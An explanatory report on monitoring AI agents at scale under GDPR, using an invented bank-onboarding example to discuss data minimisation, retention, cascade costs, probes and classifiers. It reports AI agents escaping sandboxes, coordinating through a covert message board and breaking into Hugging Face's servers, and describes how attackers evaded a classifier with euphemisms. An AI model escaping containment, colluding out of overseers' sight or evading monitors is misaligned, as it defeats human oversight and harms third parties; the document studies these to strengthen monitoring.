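# Monitoring AI agents at scale under privacy law

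## What is automated monitoring of AI agents, and why does privacy law apply to it?

Automated monitoring of AI agents uses software to read records of what the agents do, and to flag, stop or report conduct that someone ought to know about. Organisations use it because agents act too fast, and there are too many of them, for people to watch. Privacy law applies because the records contain details of customers, employees, and people who have never dealt with the organisation. A monitor can usually catch more when it has more to read, but data protection law allows an organisation to read and keep only what it needs for a stated purpose.

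Data protection is also a reason to monitor agents. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published *Tech futures*, a report on agents. It lists systems with no measures to monitor or stop their activity among the poorly built ones that raise the risk of harm. So monitoring agents too little can be a data protection problem, as can recording too much.

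### Agents, traces and monitors

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment service, whereas a chatbot without tools only takes in text and returns text. Both may use the same underlying model. The *Introduction* to the ICO's report explains that developers make an agent by connecting a large language model (a statistical model trained on vast amounts of text) to databases, memory and other software. Definitions vary, and some vendors sell plain chatbots as "agents", a use the ICO excludes. Under the definition proposed in *Mind the Gap* (2026), an agent must also need little human intervention once someone has set its goal.

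If a chatbot misreads a passport, it produces a wrong sentence that a person may or may not act on, but an agent that makes the same mistake can go on to refuse to open the account. Agents can also take different routes to the same goal, so the instructions alone aren't enough to work out what an agent did on a given run. The ICO expects that explaining an agent's actions may require an intensive investigation of its logs.

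A trace is the log of one agent run. It contains the prompts, the model's written reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the times. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) divide a trace into six kinds of event: user messages, agent replies, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. Their software labels events with the categories of personal data they contain and the purposes they serve. For example, a look-up of a shopper's order might have the labels "email", "order number" and "support".

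A monitor is an automated system that reads all or part of an agent's traces and acts on what it finds. It may be a set of fixed rules or an AI model. Its simplest action is to log a step and let the agent continue. It can also flag the step for later review, stop the agent before the step takes effect, or escalate the case to a person who decides. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes real-time monitoring, in which software tracks an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and then halts the run or calls in a human. The monitor that Kahani and colleagues built can also remove an unnecessary item of personal data from a tool call and check the call again.

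According to Partnership on AI, how much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and what its design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. A log is probably enough for an agent that drafts meeting invitations. For an agent that sends money, the monitor has to check payments before they go out, because a log is little help once the money has gone to the wrong account.

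### Who does the monitoring

Up to four parties may monitor the same run, and each has a different view of it.

The provider is the company that makes the AI model and offers access to it. When the model runs on the provider's servers, everything the model reads passes through them, including the results of tool calls, because the model needs those results to choose its next step. The provider often knows little about the business context of a run, such as whether the person giving instructions had the authority to give them.

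The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. It can check a trace against its own customer records and staff permissions, so it is best placed to judge whether an action was right. Its view also has gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users supply.

A tool or cloud platform receives the part of the run that touches its service. For example, a company that screens names against sanctions lists receives a name and a birth date, but does not know what the agent did with the answer. A public authority, such as a financial supervisor or data protection regulator, would more typically ask for records after something has gone wrong than watch runs live.

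These layers can support one another. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* outlines an arrangement where suppliers build in basic protections, organisations add their own limits on what an agent may open, and users control what they share. Layering can also create more copies of personal data. If the provider, deployer and platform each keep a log, one applicant's birth date may be stored in three places, each with its own deletion schedule.

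### One run at a bank

This report's running example is an invented bank that uses agents to take on new customers. The agents carry out 10,000 onboarding runs a day, each of which has 50 steps and concerns one new applicant. One run might go like this.

| Steps | What the agent does | Whose personal data enter the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Opens the application form and the passport scan | The applicant: name, birth date, address, email address, passport number, photograph |
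| 9–20 | Reads an electricity bill and a payslip | The applicant's salary and employer; the partner whose name is also on the bill; the payroll clerk who signed the payslip |
| 21–34 | Searches sanctions and fraud lists | Strangers who share the applicant's name |
| 35–44 | Asks a bank employee to settle a doubtful match | The employee: name, time of the decision, reasons given |
| 45–50 | Opens the account and writes to the applicant | The applicant: account number and outcome |

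Discussions of user privacy tend to miss the partner, the clerk and the strangers. None of them uses the agent, is a customer of the bank, or has any reason to suspect that the trace exists. If an average file names two such people, one day's traces hold data on about 20,000 of them, assuming no one appears twice.

The bank also could not avoid the problem by keeping sensitive details away from the agent. One of the four test agents in the study by Kahani and colleagues handles bank onboarding, and its identity checks need an address, a birth date, an email address and a government ID. A simple filter that blocked every tool call containing a sensitive field stopped 98 to 100% of this agent's harmless conversations.

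### The legal terms, applied to the run

The EU's main law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); the UK has its own version, the UK GDPR. The GDPR applies to personal data in a trace even if only a machine reads it. Its opening articles, reproduced in *CHAPTER I* by Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), cover processing "wholly or partly by automated means", and processing includes recording, storing, consulting, using and erasing data. A monitor that scans the payslip and discards it a second later has therefore processed it. If the bank has an establishment in the EU, the regulation applies to that establishment's activities wherever the servers are.

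**Personal data** are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the **data subject**. The passport number and the clerk's signature are both personal data. A monitor also creates personal data. If it attaches the note "possible forged document" to the run, that note relates to the applicant, whether or not it is true. If it scores how often the employee in steps 35–44 approves doubtful matches, it evaluates someone's performance at work, which the CNPD text gives as an example of profiling.

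The **controller** decides why and how to use personal data, and a **processor** handles that data on the controller's behalf. The bank is a controller because it decides to check applicants and to use agents to do it. A provider that runs the model only on the bank's instructions is a processor. If the provider also reads the traces to find out whether anyone is misusing its model, it has chosen a purpose of its own, and for that reading it looks more like a controller. The ICO lists the division of these roles along the supply chain among the new risks that agents bring.

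**Data minimisation** is the rule that an organisation may use only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose. Under the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The data a monitor may use therefore depends on how the bank words the monitor's purpose. To check that no agent opens an account before the sanctions search is complete, a monitor needs the names of the tools and the order of the calls, but not the passport photograph. To check whether a forger has hidden instructions to the agent in the text of a payslip, it has to read the payslip. The monitor does not necessarily need a birth date just because the identity check does.

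**Storage limitation** means that an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. The retention window is how long the organisation keeps a record before deleting it. Suppose the bank's reviewers settle every alert within 30 days and the bank has no other use for the traces. After those 30 days, the partner's name on the electricity bill serves no purpose, and the bank has to delete it or remove its link to the person.

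**Pseudonymised data** are data that an organisation can tie to a person only with additional information, which it holds separately and protects. The bank might replace the applicant's name with "A-4821" throughout the trace and keep the key in another system. The trace remains personal data for the bank, which has the key, but may not be personal data for somebody without it. The Court of Justice of the EU established this in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), which arose under the parallel rules for EU institutions. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for every holder, because coding may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. It also held that the duty to inform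 people depends on the controller's position when it collects the data. By the same reasoning, a bank that plans to send coded traces to an auditor would have to tell its applicants, even if the auditor could never identify them.

On 21 October 2026 the EU member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on this point, set out in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). It would keep the present definition of personal data and add an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data fall within it, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The position changes nothing yet, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In any case, replacing a name with a code protects people less than it seems to. *Open Problems in AI Incident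 Governance* points to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised and aggregated data. If a trace still shows a person's employer, job title and salary, someone may be able to identify them without the key that links the code to their name.

### The open problem

The difficulty has three parts: covering many agents, keeping only what is needed, and letting outsiders check.

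The bank's agents take 500,000 steps a day. If a person needed five minutes to read one trace, reading a day's runs would take more than a hundred full-time employees. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says it is unclear whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may have to rely on supervisor agents, or on a separate system that reads the logs and intervenes. Partnership on AI warns that such systems can cost about as much as the agents they monitor. They also make mistakes. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs (its false positive rate), and nearly all runs were harmless, the bank would face about 100 false alarms a day, and each would give an employee a reason to open an applicant's file.

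Tests by Kahani and colleagues suggest that a monitor must remember earlier steps to enforce some rules, which makes it harder to keep only the data that is needed. In one type of attack, a user falsely claimed to have consented to marketing. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects personal data in single messages, missed every one of these attacks on the bank agent because it could not check whether the user had consented earlier. The researchers' own monitor, which remembers the session, stopped every violation when its labels were perfect, but missed up to 12% when they randomly dropped a tenth of the labels. They set up their agents never to refuse a request, so the results measure the monitor alone. The researchers do not present the perfect score as a guarantee for real deployments.

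Most of that monitor's rules work on labels such as "email" and "marketing", which helps privacy because the history it consults need not contain the email address itself. But some component has to read the content to label it, and enforcing the erasure rule requires knowing whose data the agent must no longer disclose. The monitor also keeps a second trace of every event it observed, including those it blocked, for compliance reviewers. If an agent tries to misuse a birth date, the birth date stays in that audit log unless someone removes it.

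Outside checking is the least developed part. *AudAgent* (2025) found no effective real-time way for users to check whether their own agents handle sensitive data in line with the stated privacy policy. That finding is about agents, not monitors, but the bank's applicants are surely worse off, since they don't run the agent and can't see the monitor. The partner on the electricity bill may not know there is anything to ask about, which the ICO calls "invisible processing". An auditor or regulator could demand the traces, but would then become another reader of the same personal data, and a bank that has properly deleted its records can show only that they are gone.

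The ICO has acknowledged how much of this is unknown. The innovation chapter of its January 2026 report, which is an early view and not guidance, lists areas where research would be valuable. The first is the extent and types of personal information that organisations must store and process to deploy and govern agents. Others include governance methods that enhance privacy, private communication between agents, and ways to find out what went wrong and put it right. When it announced the report, the ICO (2026) promised to work with developers and deployers during the year to clarify what the law requires. The bank must already limit its monitor to necessary data, yet the regulator that would judge the result lists how much data is necessary as a question for research.

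## How can monitoring keep up with many agents, and what does it cost?

Monitoring can keep up with many agents if a cheap automated check reads every run and passes only a small share to a more expensive model, which passes a few to a person. AI companies report computing costs ranging from about 1% of the cost of running the model, for a system that looks for one narrow kind of harm, to about 20%, for a much broader one. Reducing the time people spend on review is harder because, when harmful runs are rare, most alerts are false even if the monitor is accurate. Each way of reducing the work also makes some kinds of harm harder to find.

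### From capture to human review

The pipeline starts with capture, in which software records a trace of every run as the agent works. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) also uses client onboarding at a bank as an example. It argues that keeping and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at Partnership on AI, and Nguyen is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

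They give no figures for logging, but disk space is probably the smallest cost. If each step produced 20 kilobytes of text, the bank would add about 10 gigabytes a day, which is cheap to store, though the total depends on how long the bank keeps it. Having models read all that text costs more. Combining the records also costs more because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, they are held by several organisations that don't share them.

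Next, a cheap check is run on everything. It might be a fixed rule, such as "no account may be opened before the sanctions search is complete", a small language model, or a detector that reuses the agent's internal calculations. Its designers set it to flag anything even slightly suspicious, because a flag only sends the run on for a closer look. A more expensive model then reviews the flagged runs, usually with more context, and clears most of them. The rest go to a person, who can let the run continue, stop it, or try to undo what the agent did.

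Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that used little computation quickly rejected most of the negative examples and left the ambiguous ones to layers that used more.

If a check must be able to stop a step before it takes effect, the agent has to wait for the result. The bank might accept that delay before the agent opens an account in steps 45–50, but let the check on a document search run a few minutes after the search.

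### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking a run with a two-stage cascade is

C = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is the cost of the expensive model, and f is the share of runs that the cheap check passes on. Suppose the cheap check costs the bank 1 cent a run and the expensive model 30 cents. If the cheap check passes on 1% of runs, the average cost is 1.3 cents, or $130 a day. Running the expensive model on everything would cost $3,000.

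The two prices are closer in real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to guard its Claude models. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. The cheap classifier accounts for 77% of that, as the researchers report. Even if it had passed nothing on, the cost would have fallen by only another 23%, so Anthropic needed a cheaper first check to save much more.

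### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. A linear probe can monitor the model by multiplying those numbers by weights learned from labelled examples and adding up the results to get a single score for harm. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

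Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two of Google's open models. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so the researchers trained their probe on averages over 16 tokens to reduce the chance that one stray high score would get a whole conversation flagged.

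In the version that Anthropic tested on live traffic, a probe screened all of the traffic and passed about 5.5% to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system combined both scores for those cases. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055 × c2, roughly an eighth of the compute the earlier cascade used, which matches the reduction the researchers report.

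On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a detector that adds only one layer's worth of computation to the model, whereas using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) turns a single probe into a cascade that calculates additional terms only when the simpler ones leave the result uncertain. With suitable settings, this often matched the full probe with slightly more computation than a linear probe.

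*Exstill* (2026) describes a cascade for Google's Gemini models. A probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the pair does better than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the formula, because sending 8% of traffic to Flash should cost at least 8% as much as sending all of it, or about a twelfth. Perhaps the two figures come from different settings, or the inputs that the probe passed on were much shorter than average. The hardest part of the project was moving from short inputs to long ones. Anyone monitoring agents may face the same difficulty, since a 50-step trace is long.

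Probes have some clear limits:

- **Access.** Someone has to run the model to read its activations. If the bank uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider can use a probe but the bank normally can't.
- **Unfamiliar harms.** A probe learns from examples, so it may miss a kind of misconduct that its training data did not contain.
- **Harmless content on sensitive subjects.** Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

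In any cascade, the expensive model never reads a run that the cheap check has cleared, so improving the expensive model does not help catch the cases that the cheap check misses.

### Anthropic's figures, from 23.7% to about 1%

Anthropic trains its detectors, called constitutional classifiers, on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. The versions it has measured most closely block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier scored the text token by token so it could stop an answer partway through. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of a set of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards),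 compared with 14% without them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues then compared four systems. They measured how much computation each used relative to their own version of the older two-classifier design, whose computation they set at 100.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
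|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is a share of the older classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running Claude. The widely repeated fall "from 23% to 1%" combines figures from two papers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the overhead would be roughly 1% if the company applied the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Sharma and colleagues published the earlier figure, 23.7%, before that model existed. Percentage overhead also depends on the size of the model being guarded, since the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. The saving is still very large, but the two percentages don't come from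 a like-for-like test.

Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the probe was added, since the retested two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. With the probe, the cascade needed much less compute, but its refusal rate rose slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

Saving money by showing a monitor less text can be a mistake, as the second row of the table shows. Attackers had learned to have the model write about "food flavorings" when they meant chemical reagents, and a classifier that read only the answer did not flag it. Reading the question and answer together cost 50% more but cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities by about half, from 13 in 695,000 test queries to 2 in 226,000. The probe cascade had a still lower rate, 1 in about 198,000, but with counts this small, that last improvement could be chance.

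These results don't transfer directly to the bank. Spotting instructions for making a nerve agent is a narrower task than judging whether an AI agent rejected an applicant unfairly, and nobody has shown that a probe can do the latter for 1%. The refusal rates are also per query, while a run at the bank has 50 steps. If a monitor wrongly stopped 0.05% of steps, it would make about 250 errors a day. If each error fell in a different run, about one application in 40 would be interrupted.

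### When harm is rare, most alerts are false

Suppose one of the bank's 10,000 daily runs is harmful. The cheap check flags 90% of harmful runs (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false positive rate). On an average day it flags 0.9 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the runs it flags are harmful.

The expensive model then reads those 101 runs. It also has 90% recall, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs.

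| Stage | Harmful runs remaining | Harmless runs remaining | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1 | 9,999 | n/a |
| After the cheap check | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| After the expensive model | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |

Reviewers would get about six flags a day instead of 101, and roughly one in seven would correctly identify a harmful run. But the bank would catch 81% of harmful runs instead of 90%, so it would miss about one every five days.

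This result assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which may not be true. Both may flag an honest applicant who has two surnames and a payslip from abroad. At a 5% false positive rate, the expensive model would flag about 500 of the 9,999 harmless runs. If those 500 included all 100 that the cheap check had flagged, the expensive model would clear none of them, and reviewers would again face about 100 false alarms. They would also keep opening the files of the same sorts of applicants. Overlap would help with harmful runs, because if both stages catch the same cases, the cascade catches up to 90% of them instead of 81%.

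Mixing different kinds of detector should help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. But they measured this on attempted jailbreaks, so it is better evidence about which attacks the detectors miss than about which honest users they both flag.

The bank could also loosen the cheap check to catch more harmful runs. If the check then had 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate, the expensive model would read about 1,000 runs a day, which may be affordable, and the cascade would catch 89% of harmful runs. But reviewers would receive about 51 flags a day instead of six, so the cost formula should also include the share of runs that reach a person multiplied by the cost of that person's time.

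### The load on human reviewers

If each review took 20 minutes, 101 flags a day would take about 34 hours to review, and six would take two hours. Reviews may take longer than that. In Srikumar and Nguyen's example, a reviewer has to determine whether an onboarding agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of the field as well as skill in sorting alerts.

They expect alert fatigue, in which people who face a stream of mostly false alarms start to miss the real ones. Cybersecurity analysts already deal with thousands of alerts a day, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, according to the article. That figure covers burnout from the job as a whole, so it doesn't show how much comes from false alarms. But the bank's reviewers would be in a similar position, because six out of seven alerts would be false alarms even if the cascade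 worked as designed.

The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers an alert in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's rule for the highest-priority alerts in its own research. Such an alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The bank could adopt the same rule for six applications a day without much trouble. With 101 a day, it would regularly hold up honest customers because its reviewers were busy.

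### Sampling and summaries

An organisation can check a random sample instead of everything. Srikumar and Nguyen point to NetFlow, a protocol for recording network traffic, which cybersecurity teams use to log, for example, one packet in every 1,000. At that rate, the bank would examine ten runs a day. It would learn a lot about common faults, such as agents that often misread electricity bills. But if one run a day were harmful, the sample would include a harmful run only about once every three years.

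Sampling works better as a check on a cascade. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes have not flagged to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This lets the company find out what the probes miss. In the bank example, a 5% sample of unflagged runs would add about 495 a day to the 101 that the expensive model already reads, and f would rise from 1% to 6%. The expensive model would wrongly flag about 25 of the extra runs, so reviewers would have about 31 flags a day instead of six. The sample would catch a missed harmful run only about once every 200 days. The method makes more sense for a company with far more traffic, or for one that keeps the sample separate and uses it only to measure errors.

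Hierarchical summarisation, or making summaries of summaries, can reveal harm that no single run shows. A model would write a few sentences about each of the bank's 10,000 runs, summarise those summaries in batches of 100, and then turn the 100 batch summaries into a daily report. A reviewer might learn from the report that 40 applicants in one day submitted payslips from the same employer with the same layout. A cascade that checked runs one at a time might clear all 40, because each could look normal on its own.

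Summarising saves people time because they read one report instead of thousands of traces, but a model still has to read every trace in full. Each round of summarising also loses details, such as a single odd run among 10,000. If the first summary leaves out that an agent skipped the sanctions search, later summaries can't recover that fact. The method therefore complements checks on individual runs but can't replace them. The summaries may also contain personal data, unless the bank uses one of the aggregation methods designed to protect privacy.

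### Monitoring high-risk work more closely

Srikumar and Nguyen mainly propose tiering monitoring by risk. They argue that engineering budgets, rather than risk, now determine what companies monitor. They want companies to log enough detail to be useful, but not every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor most heavily where mistakes would be most serious. A company can start before the industry agrees on a shared format for traces. Srikumar and Nguyen would like that format to include rules about what companies log, who can read the logs and how long companies keep them.

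One way to set the tiers is to use Partnership on AI's three factors: stakes, reversibility and affordances (what an agent's design lets it do). The last column shows how they apply to the bank, assuming its agents have a fixed set of tools and keep no memory from one applicant to the next.

| Factor | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less | The bank's onboarding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Access to sensitive personal or financial data; regulated high-risk work | Scheduling; summarising content | High: it reads passports and payslips |
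| Reversibility | Payments; deleting data; sending messages | Work in a test environment | Mixed: staff can close an account but can't unsend a letter |
| Affordances | Choosing and combining tools; memory across sessions | Fixed tools and workflows; memory limited to the task | Limited |

The bank would do better to rank steps by stakes than to rank whole agents, which would put all 10,000 onboarding runs in the top tier and save nothing. A simple rule could check the search of the sanctions list, while an expensive model could check the decision to refuse an applicant before the letter goes out. Partnership on AI similarly recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything.

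Tiering misses harm that starts in a step that seems low-risk. Reading a payslip changes nothing in the bank's systems, so it looks low-risk. But if a forger has hidden instructions in the payslip, the failure starts there and only becomes visible when the agent opens the account 30 steps later. A monitor that reads only the final steps may find a normal account opening. Tiers also go out of date. For example, the risk from an agent that drafts internal notes changes when someone connects it to the email system.

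### How much of its agents' work OpenAI monitors

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour during such evaluations, so they could not have caught the agents, however good they were.

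OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the company's current monitoring system. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI monitors every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors most work by models that it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, and all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools.

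The system is a cascade of four layers, each of which costs more than the one before and can use more of the surrounding data. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. An investigative agent can then go through the agent's whole history and run code to test what happened. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person.

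OpenAI's most advanced training runs and internal Codex traffic are so sensitive that the company sends them straight to the reviewer model, skipping the probes, NDTV Profit reports. For that traffic, f in the cost formula is 1 and the probes save nothing. The reviewer model checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

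In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, with large differences between workloads. It had not yet extended monitoring to Astra's customers, which it says carries a "significant compute cost". Anthropic's figure of 1% is lower mostly because its classifiers do a different job. They look for dangerous weapons content in an exchange, while OpenAI's monitors check long sequences of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The bank's needs look more like OpenAI's, so 20% is probably the safer figure for its budget.

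The evidence that this spending works comes from OpenAI itself. In a replay of the July incident, the company's new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents had actually breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. A replay is also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had already studied what the agents did. A live case from September is more persuasive. A model in training used a fault in the internet's address look-up system to escape an environment that should have been sealed. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

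The volume of agents' work keeps growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's daily use of AI agents in October at $2,400 at list prices, up 62% from September. If monitoring continues to take a fixed share of computing power, its cost will rise as fast as agent use.

### Restricting agents instead of watching them

Srikumar and Nguyen also address the objection that companies should restrict what agents can do instead of monitoring them, for example by giving them fewer tools or running them in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They agree that such limits matter, but reply that relying on limits alone assumes a company can predict how its agents will fail, and that monitoring is for the failures it can't predict.

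This reply slightly understates the value of restrictions. If the bank's onboarding agent has no access to the payment system, it can't send money, even if something goes wrong that nobody predicted. But restrictions can't prevent harm that an agent does with the tools it needs for its job. For example, an agent that is allowed to reject applicants can reject the wrong ones. Restrictions can also fail without anyone noticing, as the sealed environment did in September, so monitoring is still needed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, therefore combines sandboxes and blocking safeguards with monitoring.

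Restrictions also help the bank protect applicants' privacy. If it removes the payment tool, it no longer needs a monitor to read applicants' files for signs of misdirected payments. The bank should therefore restrict whatever it can before deciding what its monitor has to read.

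## What must a monitor record, and how long does it need the records?

What a monitor must record depends on the record's purpose. A monitor that stops harmful actions has to read a run as it happens, but it can discard the content once the run ends. Spotting a pattern across many runs requires stored history, though often in a reduced form. Investigating an incident or hearing an appeal usually requires the content itself, but only for the runs in question. There is little evidence on how long each record stays useful. The number of people whose details appear in traces is a better reason to delete them than disk space, which is rarely a concern because text is cheap to store.

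### What the records are for

Stopping an action requires the least storage. To check the order of the agent's steps, the monitor needs only metadata about each step, such as the tool's name and the time of the call, but it needs the text of a payslip to find instructions hidden there. It can hold either kind of data in working memory and delete it when the run ends. Deleting it much earlier would be risky, because mistakes can take many steps to show. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent that uses an out-of-date record at step 3 and fails at step 18.

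The main argument for keeping records longer is that some harm only shows up across multiple runs. If a forger spread the 40 matching payslips from the earlier example over 20 days, even a daily report would cover only two. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on the July break-in by the company's agents, similarly warns that groups of agents can build on one another's progress and combine weaknesses into an attack that nobody would see by assessing each weakness separately.

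The retention window determines how slowly a forger must submit payslips to avoid detection. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 similar payslips, a 30-day window lets it catch anyone who submits at least two every three days. A 183-day window lets it also catch someone who submits one every nine days. A slower forger escapes both, and no window is long enough to catch every pattern.

The bank may not have to keep the payslips themselves. It could keep a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, so the monitor can count repeats without storing the employer's name. Hashes have three weaknesses here:

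- Changing a single letter changes the hash, so the bank has to standardise the data first.
- Some hashes are easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and a computer can hash them all in a moment. A secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but the bank still has the key.
- Someone has to decide in advance what to compare. If investigators later suspect that a forger reused a photograph, hashes of employers' names won't help them.

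The bank must keep content for appeals, but only from a small share of runs. Metadata may show when the agent refused an applicant, but not whether it had misread the payslip. The person who hears the appeal needs the document, the agent's stated reasons, the monitor's verdict and any employee's decision. If the bank refuses 3% of applicants, that means keeping the content of 300 runs a day until the time for complaints has passed. Accepted applications can also lead to complaints, for example when someone discovers that a thief opened an account in their name. But the bank probably already keeps the passport scan in its customer file, so the trace could hold a reference to the scan and a hash of it instead of a second copy.

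To measure the monitor's errors, the bank has to keep a sample of content for a short time. Reviewers can count the false alerts, keep the totals and delete the traces. Misses are harder to measure, because someone has to read runs that the monitor cleared. If reviewers read 300 of these at random and find no harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. To be as confident that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful, they would have to read about 30,000, or three days of the bank's runs. The bank could instead test the monitor on runs with invented applicants and known faults. That exposes no real person's data, but it shows only how well the monitor catches the kinds of fault that the testers thought of.

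The table applies these uses to each type of record.

| Record | Main uses | Personal data exposed | Evidence on how long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Stopping actions, reconstruction, appeals | What applicants, employees and the agent wrote, including reasons for a refusal | Anthropic has a 30-day rule; investigators of the July incident used transcripts up to 40 days old |
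| Reasoning | Reconstruction, appeals | The agent's guesses about people, such as a suspicion of forgery | The same 40 days; no tested minimum |
| Tool-call arguments | Stopping actions, reconstruction | Search terms such as a name and birth date | None for this record alone |
| Tool results | Finding hidden instructions, appeals | Whole documents, including details of the partner, the payroll clerk and strangers with similar names | None for this record alone |
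| Times and identifiers | Finding patterns, putting events in order, joining records | Who dealt with whom and when; employees' working habits | The EU AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems, but a legal minimum doesn't show what a monitor needs |
| The monitor's verdict | Appeals, measuring errors | A suspicion about an applicant or employee, which may be false | None; the deadline for complaints gives a practical limit |
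| Hashes | Detecting altered records, counting repeats | Little on their own, unless someone can guess the original data | None |

None of the periods in the last column comes from a test of how much more a monitor misses when it has less history. A company with old traces could run one by giving the same monitor 7, 30 and 90 days of history and comparing what it missed. Until someone does, choosing 30 days over 20 or 60 is mostly a matter of judgement.

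### What the records showed about the July incident

The attack on Hugging Face shows what investigators can learn from detailed records. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but they began leaving messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

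The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries they pieced together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens.

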